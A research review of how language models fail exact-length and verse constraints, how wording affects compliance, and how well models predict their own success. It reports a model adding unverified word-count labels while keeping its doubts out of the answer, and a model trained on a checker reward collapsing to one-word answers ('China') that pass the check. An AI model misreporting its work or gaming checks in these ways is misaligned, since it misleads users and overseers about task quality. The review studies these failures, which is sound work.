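WISE mostly measures quick, short answers. Zhan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off and capped the output at 120 tokens, which is enough for a twelve-word answer but leaves little room to draft and count. Very short answers are also easy to get wrong, because one extra word is a failure. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-5.5 would miss a word count if it could check a draft first.

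IFEval++ is the closest comparison with reasoning turned on. Dong and colleagues enabled reasoning for every model that supported it, so GPT-5 fell from 95.9% to 78.4% even with reasoning. They also varied the amount of reasoning in four models. More reasoning usually raised reliable@10, most clearly for GPT-5-mini, but sometimes lowered it for Qwen3-32B. Generating several answers and keeping one that passed the checker also helped. Reasoning wasn't essential, since the most reliable open model, Llama 3.3 70B, doesn't use it.

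Reasoning probably reduces the effect of wording on compliance but doesn't eliminate it. It is unclear how much of WISE's 20-point gap would remain with reasoning. IFEval++ mixes rewording with other changes, most of its word limits are looser than an exact count, and Zhan and colleagues did not compare the same model with reasoning on and off. The newest models in WISE date from spring 2026, and later ones may well be less sensitive to wording.

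### How people phrase their requests

Ordinary rewordings can lower scores, as can odd ones like "Use no word count except eight", which few people would ever type. In WISE, scores fell by 10 points with "Do not use more or fewer than eight words" and by 18 with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight". Plain rewording caused only small losses in IFEval++, which gives some support to the view that only odd sentences cause trouble and users can safely ignore the problem.

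Prohibitions are common in real requests. *WildIFEval* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) collected 7,523 requests with constraints from Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out chatbots. Instructions to include or avoid something were among the most frequent kinds, and about one constraint in eight began with "Do", presumably often as part of "Do not". The share in the original requests may differ, because a language model extracted the constraints and may have rephrased them. Length limits, the kind of constraint WISE tests, were the hardest for the models to meet.

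An instruction not to use a word can even make that word more likely. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied such instructions, such as a request for the capital of France without the word "Paris". The instruction had this effect in 27% of the cases where the model used the forbidden word.

A normally worded instruction can also fail because of its place in the prompt. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested three models on prompts that combined IFEval constraints with other tasks, including mathematics problems and news summaries. When the prompt made the constraint stand out, compliance stayed between 90% and 100%. When the constraint was just part of the request, compliance fell as the other task got harder. Many real requests are like this, with a formatting rule in the middle of a difficult task.

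These studies don't measure how often rewording affects models in everyday use, because users didn't write the test prompts. Zhan and colleagues wrote WISE's sentences themselves, and a language model wrote the cousin prompts in IFEval++. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Say It Another Way* that uncontrolled machine rewordings differ from what users write. They limited their rewordings to specific changes, such as a more formal style or African American English, and filtered out unnatural results. On tests of knowledge and social bias, these controlled rewordings revealed weaknesses that uncontrolled ones had missed. Unrealistic test prompts can therefore understate a model's sensitivity to wording as well as exaggerate it.

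### Why a list of abilities is not enough

In WISE's first run, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 55% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" but only 5% of the time with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". If a user asked whether it could write to an exact length, "about half the time" would be a fair answer only for the first wording. GPT-5 has the same problem on IFEval++, where it passed the original prompt but failed at least one of the nine cousin prompts in about 95 of the 541 cases.

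A model in this position can't accurately state its limits as a list of tasks it can and cannot do. A list with word counts under "can" and poems without the letter e under "cannot" leaves out the wording, the number and the rest of the request, which all affect the result. The list could still be a useful summary of averages, particularly for constraints such as titles, where wording hardly matters.

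Advance prediction avoids part of this problem because the model sees the actual request. But the model would have to lower its estimate for changes that most people would consider irrelevant, such as moving a number to the end of a sentence. Small models show little sign of doing this. Dong and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to rate, from 0 to 9, how confident they were of following a prompt, using 1,200 prompts of which each model had followed half. The AUROC was 0.549 for Qwen3-8B and 0.518 for Qwen2.5-7B, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

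*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) found much the same with reworded trivia questions. The researchers asked two small models whether they could answer each version. Llama 3.1 8B nearly always answered yes, and its predictions were right less than half the time on one set and 17% of the time on a harder set.

Larger models may do better. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 81% to 36% when the number moved to the end of the sentence. Zhan and colleagues did not ask any model for a prediction, so their results can't show whether Opus would have predicted the drop.

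## How well-written text misses its required structure

Wording changes how often a model misses a word count, but doesn't explain why well-written sentences miss it at all. A few preceding words are often enough to choose a next word that reads well, but not to judge a count, an ending or a verse form. Someone who sees only "our darkest nights with borrowed", from the Moon sentence, can tell that "sunlight" is a good next word, but not whether it is the twelfth or thirteenth.

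To end a sentence on its twelfth word, a model has to track how many words it has written, compare that number with the target, and choose words that let the sentence finish there. Researchers have traced these steps inside models mostly in smaller tasks, such as counting letters, breaking lines and finding rhymes.

### Letters hidden in tokens

The usual explanation for miscounted letters is that models read tokens and not letters. But tokens don't make an exact count impossible, as *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) shows with a short proof. If $c(z)$ is the number of r's in token $z$, a text made of the tokens $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ contains

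$$c(z_1) + c(z_2) + \cdots + c(z_n)$$

r's in total. If "strawberry" arrives as "str", "aw" and "berry", the sum is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. The vocabulary is finite, so a model could in principle store the count for every token and add them up. Models do learn some spelling: *Broken Tokens?* (2025) cites findings that the stored representations of tokens contain information about their letters, especially in larger models.

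In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested whether small models use this information. They gave 12 models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, and the model had to answer in the next token, so it could not spell out the word first. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Gemma and Qwen models nearly always answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers about evenly.

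A model processes each token in a series of layers, and the researchers trained probes on the activations at every layer. The probes could recover the correct count from the early and middle layers, even for words they had not been trained on. In these small models, a few components in the last layers then lowered the probability of the correct answer, and the models gave the wrong number.

### Keeping track of a position

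*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) gives the most detailed account of a running count. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku performs a task that few users request, continuing text whose lines break at a fixed width, as they often do in source code, old emails and scanned documents. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines and predict where the next break belongs.

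In one of their examples, lines hold up to 50 characters and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters with the space before it, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 characters and fits.

In its first two layers, Haiku adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break to estimate its position in the line. It similarly estimates the line width from the distance between earlier breaks. Attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, then compare the two numbers. Different heads respond at different distances from the edge, and together they indicate how many characters are left. Near the end of its computation, the model combines this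 with the length of the word it is about to write and predicts a break if the word won't fit.

To test whether Haiku uses this count, the researchers replaced the activations for a count of 42 characters with those for other counts, and the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. But the count is approximate. Probes on an early layer were typically off by about five characters, and the representation gets coarser as the line gets longer.

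Irrelevant text can also disturb the count. The characters "@@" mark a new section in records of code changes. When the researchers inserted them into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, some attention heads attended to them as well as to the last line break, and the model no longer predicted the next line break correctly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

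Haiku's skill at line breaks does not mean it can write exactly twelve words. Fixed-width text is common in training data, and the model only has to decide whether one more word fits, because the sentence can continue on the next line. An internal count may also work only over a limited range. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) measured how closely a model's representation of character counts followed a regular spiral. The fit was fairly good between 20 and 150 characters ($R^2$ = 0.69, where 1 is perfect) but poor when the range extended to 300 ($R^2$ = 0.18). Training the model on line breaking barely improved the fit over the longer range.

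### Preparing an ending

A line break requires the model to look one word ahead, while a sentence of exact length may require it to look several words ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a strict standard for calling this planning. The model must represent a later word internally, and that representation must cause the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it.

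In the researchers' simplest test, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", it must already have selected "accountant". Qwen3 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter version wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. When the researchers switched off the internal features for the planned word, it wrote "an" less often.

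Rhymes require more foresight. In an earlier Anthropic study that Hanna and Ameisen describe, Claude 3.5 Haiku received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It represented "rabbit" before starting the next line and wrote the line to end with that word. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models 985 opening lines, and the larger models completed more than half of the couplets with a rhyme. They often identified a rhyme early but rarely shaped the rest of the line to suit it.

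Other studies of open models disagree about how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds that most of the models it tested carry information about the coming rhyme at the line break but don't rely on it there.

There is similar evidence for length. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, used probes to predict the length of a response from activations before its first token. Hanna and Ameisen object that an output can be predictable without being planned, as when a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6. Even if the activations do reflect a plan, a rough expectation of length is much less specific than a plan to finish on the twelfth word.

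### How far lengths miss

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested length instructions over a much wider range than IFEval did. It combined 360 writing tasks in English and Chinese with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and three kinds of limit: "equal to", "at most" and "at least". The study ran the resulting 10,800 prompts on 26 models.

LIFEBench gives partial credit for near misses. If $d$ is the difference between actual and requested length, divided by the requested length, the score for an "equal to" instruction is

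$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 100\,e^{5d} & \text{if } d < 0,\\ 100\,e^{-2d} & \text{if } d \geq 0. \end{cases}$$

Zhang and colleagues penalise answers that are too short more than answers that are too long, because a user can delete extra words. When a prompt asks for twelve words, an eleven-word answer scores 66 and a thirteen-word answer scores 85.

Only three models averaged 60 or more when asked for an exact length: OpenAI's o3-mini (75.4), Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning (61.3) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.0). On "at most" instructions, which any sufficiently short answer satisfies, 19 models scored above 90. Scores for exact lengths were lowest on long texts. At 4,096 words or more, no model consistently scored above 40, the score for a text 18% too short. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

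Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to add a word count to the end of their answers. In their examples, when the requested length was short, the models wrote too much and reported fewer words than they had written. When it was long, they wrote too little and reported more words than they had written. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, reported the requested number even when its text had a different length, apparently repeating the target without counting.

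In *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure separately the kinds of error that make a text the wrong length, using models such as GPT-4o. Counting errors contributed most, followed by errors in recognising what counts as a word, then difficulty finishing at the target without spoiling the text. Planning errors were the smallest. Planning here meant writing out a word budget for each part of the answer. This is a different skill from preparing an ending silently, and it is easier because the model only has to choose numbers that add up to the right total.

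Yuan and colleagues found that models recognise words more accurately than tokens. Although models write in tokens, a token limit is therefore not necessarily easier for them to meet than a word limit. *Length Value Model* (2026) uses a variant of LIFEBench with token limits, LIFEBench-token.

### What reasoning and counting programs change

If silent counting is the main difficulty, a visible count should help. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee (2025) told models to write, before each word, how many words remained. A five-word answer starts with 5 and the first word, then 4 and the second word, and so on down to 0. A program removes the numbers afterwards. The table shows how often models hit the exact length when asked for English texts of 1 to 1,000 words.

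| Model | Plain request | With countdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 5.6% | 80.9% |
| o4-mini (a reasoning model) | 41.6% | 51.2% |

The countdown turns a hidden count into a visible pattern that the model can continue from the previous number. On another test, however, a judging model rated GPT-4.1's answers lower in quality with the countdown. Letting GPT-4.1 write a free draft first recovered part of the loss. The method also works poorly for some models, such as o4-mini, which sometimes refused or stopped after the first few numbers.

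The gains from reasoning alone vary. Without the countdown, Qwen3-32B improved only from 0.6% to 5.6%. On LIFEBench's exact lengths, reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 55.4 to 61.3, left Qwen3-32B's almost unchanged and lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 48.4 to 44.0. Zhang and colleagues read Claude's reasoning and found that it drafted an answer, counted the words and revised. This helped somewhat with short texts but failed with long ones. Numbering every word of a thousand-word draft takes far more than a thousand words of reasoning, and the model has to do it again after each revision.

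In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked small models to estimate the length of summaries they had written, and found that the errors grew with the length of the text. They then paused the models after each sentence and inserted the current total from a counting program, which takes almost no computation to run. When Qwen3-8B wrote biographies of 100 to 400 words, the share of biographies within ten words of the target rose from 8.6% to 73.7%. When the limit was a number of sentences, exact matches rose from 26.4% to 97.9%. Ratings of the biographies' quality hardly changed.

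A model that can run code can get the same help by counting the words in a draft and then revising it, but it still has to run the program and act on the result. Even with a running total, Qwen3-8B missed the target length by more than ten words in about a quarter of the biographies.

Training can also improve counting. In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) rewarded four small models for meeting length limits and also trained them to count the words in their own earlier answers. Scores on three length tests rose by about 21 points on average, 4.6 points more than with the best reinforcement learning method that lacked the counting exercise.

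### Verse

Fixed verse forms require certain relations between lines as well as correct counts. The haiku is short enough for strong models to manage. *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026) checked whether generated haiku had a suitable season word and the 5-7-5 pattern of morae (Japanese sound units shorter than many syllables). All of Gemini 2.5's haiku passed, as did 91.7% of GPT-5's and 62.5% of those by the small model StableLM-7B. The samples may have been small, since 11 passes out of 12 would give 91.7%.

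Longer forms are harder even for a specialised system. *Jiuge-Tuiqiao* (2026) presents a program that writes classical Chinese poetry, which has strict rules about the tones of the syllables. In a test with 80 requests, its poems always had the right length and rhymes. For one four-line form, 96% of the lines had a correct tone pattern, but only 65% of the poems were correct as a whole. If errors in the lines were independent, about 86% of the poems would have had four correct lines. The further drop to 65% presumably comes from rules that link the tones of one line to those of another. Only 15% to 25% of the eight-line poems were fully correct.

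A text can also meet a required count but break the required pattern. In *Chandomitra* (2025), a study of Sanskrit verse, 21.6% of the generated texts had the required 32 syllables but broke the metre, which also fixes where heavy and light syllables go. An acrostic, in which the first letters of the lines spell a word, should need less planning because the model can handle each letter when it starts that line, but the model must have learned how its tokens are spelled.

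### A letter in sentences of 12 and 18 words

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a model to report separately on whether its answers had followed the instructions. One example shows the model's reasoning before it missed the required structure, the answer itself and its later report on that answer. A user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport for the first time, with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, starting with 12.

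According to the model's reasoning, the counts had to be exact, which was hard to ensure by hand. Its conclusion was, "We should approximate but may not be exact." The model then wrote a lively letter about tennis with a number in brackets after each sentence: "(12)" after the greeting to the chef's patrons, "(18)" after a sentence about swapping a tasting spoon for a racquet, and "(12)" again after the next sentence. The published part of the answer did not warn the user that the numbers might be wrong.

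When later prompted for a report by a system message, the model went through the instructions one by one, marking the description of the sport as a success and the word counts as a failure. In OpenAI's paraphrase of the report, the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words, and the model had "made an attempt but failed to actually satisfy the counts".

OpenAI published the exchange in translation, so counting the English words doesn't show how many words the original sentences had. The evidence for the miss is the model's report and OpenAI's description of the labels as "purported word counts". Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the model had trained with a grader that was poor at counting. Such a grader can reward false labels, so the case can't show how often models label their text falsely in ordinary use.

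It does show that a model can express doubt in its reasoning and leave it out of its answer. Xie and Lee's countdown also puts numbers in the text, but each number comes before a word and affects when the model stops, while a label comes after a finished sentence and can't change that sentence's length. The model can also copy the label from the request, as GLM-4-9B-Chat apparently did with its word counts.

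### Passing the check and neglecting the task

The opposite failure is a text that meets its constraints but is useless as an answer. This can happen when developers use checkers to train models as well as test them. After Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 this way, its IFBench score rose but its score for overall answer quality fell.

Goldstein and colleagues compared two training rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that doesn't use reasoning. The first, which came with Pyatkin and colleagues' training set IFTrain, gives full reward if the answer meets every constraint and almost nothing otherwise, whether or not the text answers the question. The second, LIFT-Train, also scores whether the text covers the requested content, so a text that only satisfies the formatting rules gets very little reward.

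With the IFTrain reward, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of the answers earned a high reward with fewer than 30 words. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model answered "China" and got the full reward. With LIFT-Train, median length stayed between 389 and about 534 words, and no answer earned a high reward with fewer than 30 words.

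The table gives the model's scores on five tests before training and after 180 steps. Neither training set is modeled on AdvancedIF or ComplexBench, whose checklists also cover content.

| Test | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

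Each reward mainly improved scores on the tests that resemble it. LIFT-Train did slightly better on the last two tests, where no score moved by more than two points. The 16-point gain on IFBench may be partly due to shorter answers, since a text of 20 words has fewer chances to break a rule than one of 200.

The two training sets also use different prompts. LIFT-Train's prompts are for documents on Wikipedia topics, which are naturally long, while IFTrain's come from real chats. Goldstein and colleagues also trained the model on a version of LIFT-Train with IFEval-style prompts and no outlines, and the answers still didn't collapse. This supports their view that the reward for content prevented the collapse, although the topics still differed. For IFTrain, they used only the checker reward, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues had proposed adding a score for general quality to limit this problem.

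### Inability or competing habits

A model may miss a constraint because it can't produce the required form, or because another habit or goal overrides the constraint. One way to separate the two is to give the model a running count and change nothing else. The count should make little difference if the model missed the length because of a habit of writing longer answers. Xiao and colleagues found that it made a large difference, with GPT-4.1 going from almost never hitting an exact length to nearly always hitting it when given a countdown. For exact lengths beyond a sentence or two, these models therefore missed mainly because they couldn't count reliably while writing.

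Other misses don't fit that explanation. How often Claude Opus 4.8 met short word counts depended heavily on the wording, so it could often write to the length it missed. Following a ban on em dashes requires no counting. In Datta and colleagues' experiment, the model contained the correct count but gave a more probable answer.

The pattern of errors can also help distinguish poor counting from habit. Poor counting should produce errors on both sides of the right number, while habit should pull answers towards particular values. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found such a pull when models counted the items in a list. In one test with eleven items, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answered "12" 85% of the time. Lists of random strings were no harder than ordinary ones, despite having about four times as many tokens per item.

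The errors on LIFEBench are harder to interpret. Models write too much when the limit is short and too little when it is long. This looks like a habit of writing at their usual length, though a model that has lost count might also fall back on that length. For very long texts, at least part of the problem is habit. At 8,192 words, models refused or cut the text short in more than 10% of cases on average, and two models specially trained on long texts scored 22 and 32 points higher at that length than the models they were built from.

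The chef's letter probably involves both causes. The model wrote in its reasoning that exact counts were hard to ensure, which suggests a limit on its ability. That limit doesn't explain the false labels, because the user hadn't asked for labels and the model could have left them out.

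## What models predict before they start

Before writing the chef's letter, the model expressed doubt about its word counts, but only in its reasoning. To study advance prediction, researchers show a model a task and ask it directly how likely it is to succeed. They then have it attempt the task separately and compare its prediction with the result.

### Getting a prediction and not a draft

In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues published the most detailed experiments of this kind. In the simplest one, the model received a programming problem and an instruction not to solve it. According to the prompt, predicting success and then failing would be "a very costly mistake". The model had to give its prediction as a percentage, with no other text. It wrote the program in a separate conversation, and automatic tests checked whether the program worked.

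Reasoning undermines this procedure, because a model that solves the problem in hidden text before it replies is rating an answer it has already worked out. The rating may be just as useful to the person who asked, but it doesn't show that the model could predict its performance before doing the work.

Barkan and colleagues got around this problem in two ways. For short tasks, they switched reasoning off so that models couldn't work out the answer before predicting, though people may not use models in that mode for hard problems. In another experiment, they chose software repairs that take many steps, such as opening files and running commands, which a model can't finish in its reasoning.

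In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, write solutions to mathematics problems. They then gave it longer and longer portions of its own solution and asked each time whether it could solve the problem correctly. The more of the solution it had, the closer its answers came to a firm yes or a firm no. Fu and colleagues compared the early answers with the model's final yes or no, not with whether the solution was right, so this result is about certainty and not accuracy.

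### Predictions about code

In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models on 1,140 Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most could still rank tasks better than chance. They tended to give higher percentages to tasks they went on to solve than to tasks they failed.

Among Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in general ability, and the models seemed to get better at ranking tasks by their chance of success. Llama and GPT models showed neither trend. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

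*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 harder tasks, each a repair to a real software project. Before each attempt, a separate run of the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the project's files but couldn't edit or run anything.

| Model | Tasks solved | AUROC before the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.62 |
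| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.53 |

These values are uncertain because there were only 100 tasks. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 0.49 to 0.78, so even the best result is consistent with guessing. Gemini's predictions averaged 99%, which makes it overconfident by 77 points and leaves almost no room to rank one task above another. On 87% of tasks, all three models agreed on whether success was more likely than failure, but they were right on only 13% of those tasks.

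Models' estimates didn't reliably improve as they worked. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models multi-step repairs and asked for a new estimate after every command, up to 70 per task. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, because their confidence rose even on tasks they would fail, though more slowly than on tasks they would solve. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models with reasoning did no better than models without it.

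Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, but it fell about as much on successes as on failures. The difference may arise because Kaddour and colleagues had a second run of the model judge the unfinished work, while Barkan and colleagues had the working model judge itself. In both studies, the change in confidence was of little use for predicting the outcome.

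*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) found a similar split between ranking and calibration in a much stronger model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, which picked 100 mathematical conjectures and forecast its chance of resolving each. Its probabilities were useful for ranking the conjectures but "badly wrong as literal success probabilities". The list was cut to 87 because of problems such as conjectures that were already resolved. The model included only conjectures it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, so the study can't show whether the model recognises problems it will probably fail.

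### A dollar won or lost

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models use their predictions. They offered each model nine contracts in sequence, each for one programming task. A model that accepted a contract earned a dollar if its program worked and lost a dollar if it didn't. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation, and the researchers instructed the model to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

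The experiment included 512 such series, built so that half of all contracts were for tasks the model could do. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, the same as declining every contract. A model that predicted its own success perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract, or $4.50 per series.

Most models learned little about which tasks they could do. Their AUROC usually rose slightly over the nine contracts, but it fell for several smaller models. Their average predicted success stayed above 50% even though they kept failing half the time. GPT-4.5 and the Claude Sonnet models still increased their profits sharply, mainly because they began to decline more contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing.

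A model can earn more by being more selective about which contracts it accepts, even if it gets no better at telling tasks apart. Suppose a model can do five of ten tasks, and four of those five are among the five it is most confident about. If it accepts all ten contracts, it wins five dollars and loses five. If it keeps the same ranking but accepts only its top five, it wins four dollars and loses one.

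Barkan and colleagues describe the decisions as approximately rational given the models' inflated estimates. If $p$ is the chance of success, accepting a contract is worth

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

dollars on average, so a model that cares only about money should accept whenever $p$ is above 50%. A model that believes it has an 80% chance expects to gain 60 cents. If its real chance is 50%, it gains nothing, although accepting was reasonable given what it believed.

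One of the two pieces of evidence for rationality is that the models followed a cut-off, accepting contracts above a certain stated probability and declining those below it. This held for nearly all decisions, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The models gave the probability and the decision in the same reply, one right after the other, which makes agreement between the two easier. Also, if a model accepts almost everything, a very low cut-off will fit almost any pattern of decisions.

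The second part is that the cut-offs fit a model that always prefers more money to less. Let $u(w)$ be the value a model places on having earned $w$ dollars so far, and $p_T$ its cut-off at that point. At the cut-off the model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so $p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$, which rearranges to

$$u(w+1) - u(w) = \frac{1-p_T}{p_T}\,\bigl[u(w) - u(w-1)\bigr].$$

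The fraction is positive for any cut-off between 0 and 1, so if one extra dollar has positive value, every other dollar does too, whatever the model decides. But a cut-off above 50% makes the fraction less than 1, which means each further dollar is worth less than the last. By this measure all the models were averse to risk, which is why a small drop in stated confidence could lead a model to decline many more contracts.

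### Asking about effort instead of confidence

Some of the overconfidence may come from asking models how confident they are. In *Beyond Confidence* (May 2026), Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues had 12 models attempt 38 kinds of task and then rate each attempt from 1 to 10 for confidence, effort, ability, understanding and three emotional qualities, such as pleasantness. Effort and ability ratings usually predicted success best, with high effort predicting failure. On the harder tasks, each model's most predictive rating had a higher AUROC than confidence, by 0.067 for proprietary models and 0.089 for open ones.

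Those gains are probably somewhat overstated. Choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results favours whichever did well by chance, and the models always rated confidence last. But effort ratings were also better calibrated than confidence ratings on average, and their advantage on hard tasks persisted in larger models.

Models gave the main ratings after answering, so the ratings aren't advance predictions. In a smaller experiment on the hard tasks, Bhattacharyya and colleagues told models to consider one or more of these qualities before either answering or declining. The table shows how accurate four of the models were on the questions they chose to answer.

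| Accuracy (%) | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5.2 mini | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer everything | 28.2 | 38.5 | 38.2 | 52.4 |
| May decline | 32.2 | 44.8 | 44.4 | 52.5 |
| Considers confidence first | 35.2 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 52.8 |
| Considers effort first | 39.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Considers ability first | 37.4 | 43.5 | 46.2 | 52.8 |
| Considers all three first | 41.5 | 45.8 | 53.4 | 53.2 |

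Claude benefited clearly more from considering effort than from considering confidence. For GPT and Gemini the difference was 0.2 points or less, and for Llama 3.3 70B considering effort was slightly worse. Gemini almost never declined, even though its ratings before the task partly predicted which questions it would get wrong. The advantage of effort over confidence is therefore well supported for finished answers, but for advance prediction the evidence comes largely from Claude.

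Effort ratings worked best on tasks that needed several steps of reasoning, while confidence and ability ratings did better on recalling facts. Writing to an exact word count seems closer to multi-step reasoning, so asking a model how much effort it would take may work better than asking how confident it is. Nobody appears to have tried this, and none of the study's eight subject areas consists of formatting instructions.

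### Knowing oneself and knowing what is hard

Someone who has never met a student can predict that the student will do better at addition than at long division. The prediction will usually be right, but it requires no knowledge of that particular student. A model's predictions about itself could work the same way. The model may have learned from its training text which tasks are hard for language models in general, and assume that those tasks are hard for it too.

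Barkan and colleagues' contracts can't separate these two kinds of knowledge. To get an even mix of successes and failures, they combined tasks that all the models they had tested could solve with tasks that all of them had failed. A model that could predict only which tasks are hard for models in general could have earned the full $4.50.

Blandfort and Pawar (September 2026) designed a test to separate the two in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how nine models behaved in different situations, using nine evaluations that covered areas such as ability, bias, flattery and rule-breaking. They ran three of the models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both with and without reasoning, which made twelve entries. They then asked each model to predict its own results and, as a control, asked it the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

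The capability evaluation comes closest to testing advance prediction. It measures how accuracy on exam-style questions varies between subjects. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with a model's actual results, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate for itself, from a description | 0.06 |
| Its estimate for AI in general, from a description | 0.10 |
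| Its estimate for itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.43 |
| Its estimate for AI in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.40 |
| Other models' estimates for themselves, averaged | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured results, averaged | 0.83 |

Seeing the questions improved the predictions a lot, but asking about the model itself made almost no difference. The best predictor of a model's results was how well the other models had done, which didn't require asking any model for a prediction.

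This is because the models mostly found the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation on this test was specific to individual models. Together with the correlation of 0.83, this estimate implies that even a perfect predictor would reach a correlation of only about 0.85, because of measurement noise.

The comparison between 0.83 and 0.43 is therefore unfair. The average of other models' results uses real test scores, which the model making the prediction didn't have. There was also so little variation specific to any model that perfect self-knowledge would hardly have raised the score. Although the capability test is good evidence that predictions can be accurate without self-knowledge, it is weak evidence that models lack self-knowledge.

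Evaluations on which models differ are more informative about self-knowledge. On two tests of agents that have to follow a company's policies, most of the variation was specific to the model. Models' predictions about themselves had correlations of 0.11 and 0.22 on these tests, against −0.09 and 0.02 for their predictions about AI in general. This could be a trace of self-knowledge, although the models saw only the start of each long interaction. Over all nine evaluations, predictions about AI in general had a slightly higher correlation than predictions about themselves (0.28 against 0.24). The leading models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at identifying what was particular to themselves.

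When the question named the model, models predicted higher scores on the capability test than when it asked about AI in general, and less harmful behaviour on the other tests that involved harm. This bias may explain some of the overconfidence in other studies, and asking how a typical AI model would do might reduce it.

Other studies find that difficulty is largely shared across models. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, had older models fill in missing facts about people and things from tables of data. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B tended to do well on the same tasks, and their results resembled each other more than they resembled those of a conventional statistical program trained on the data. So the tasks that were hard for these models weren't simply the tasks that are hard for any method. The models'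 ratings of their own skill from a description were a comparatively unreliable guide to their performance. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), two models of about 70 billion parameters, trained to predict which answers were correct, did about as well on each other's answers as on their own.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *Masked by Consensus* that shared difficulty can hide real self-knowledge. Their three small models agreed on which questions they got right about 80% of the time for facts and 75% for mathematics, so information from one model could help predict whether another would be right. When the researchers looked only at questions on which two models differed, probes that read a model's own activations did slightly better than probes that read the other model's for facts, but not for mathematics. This makes sense if a model holds some specific information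 about which facts it has stored, but the result concerns internal signals, not what a model tells a user.

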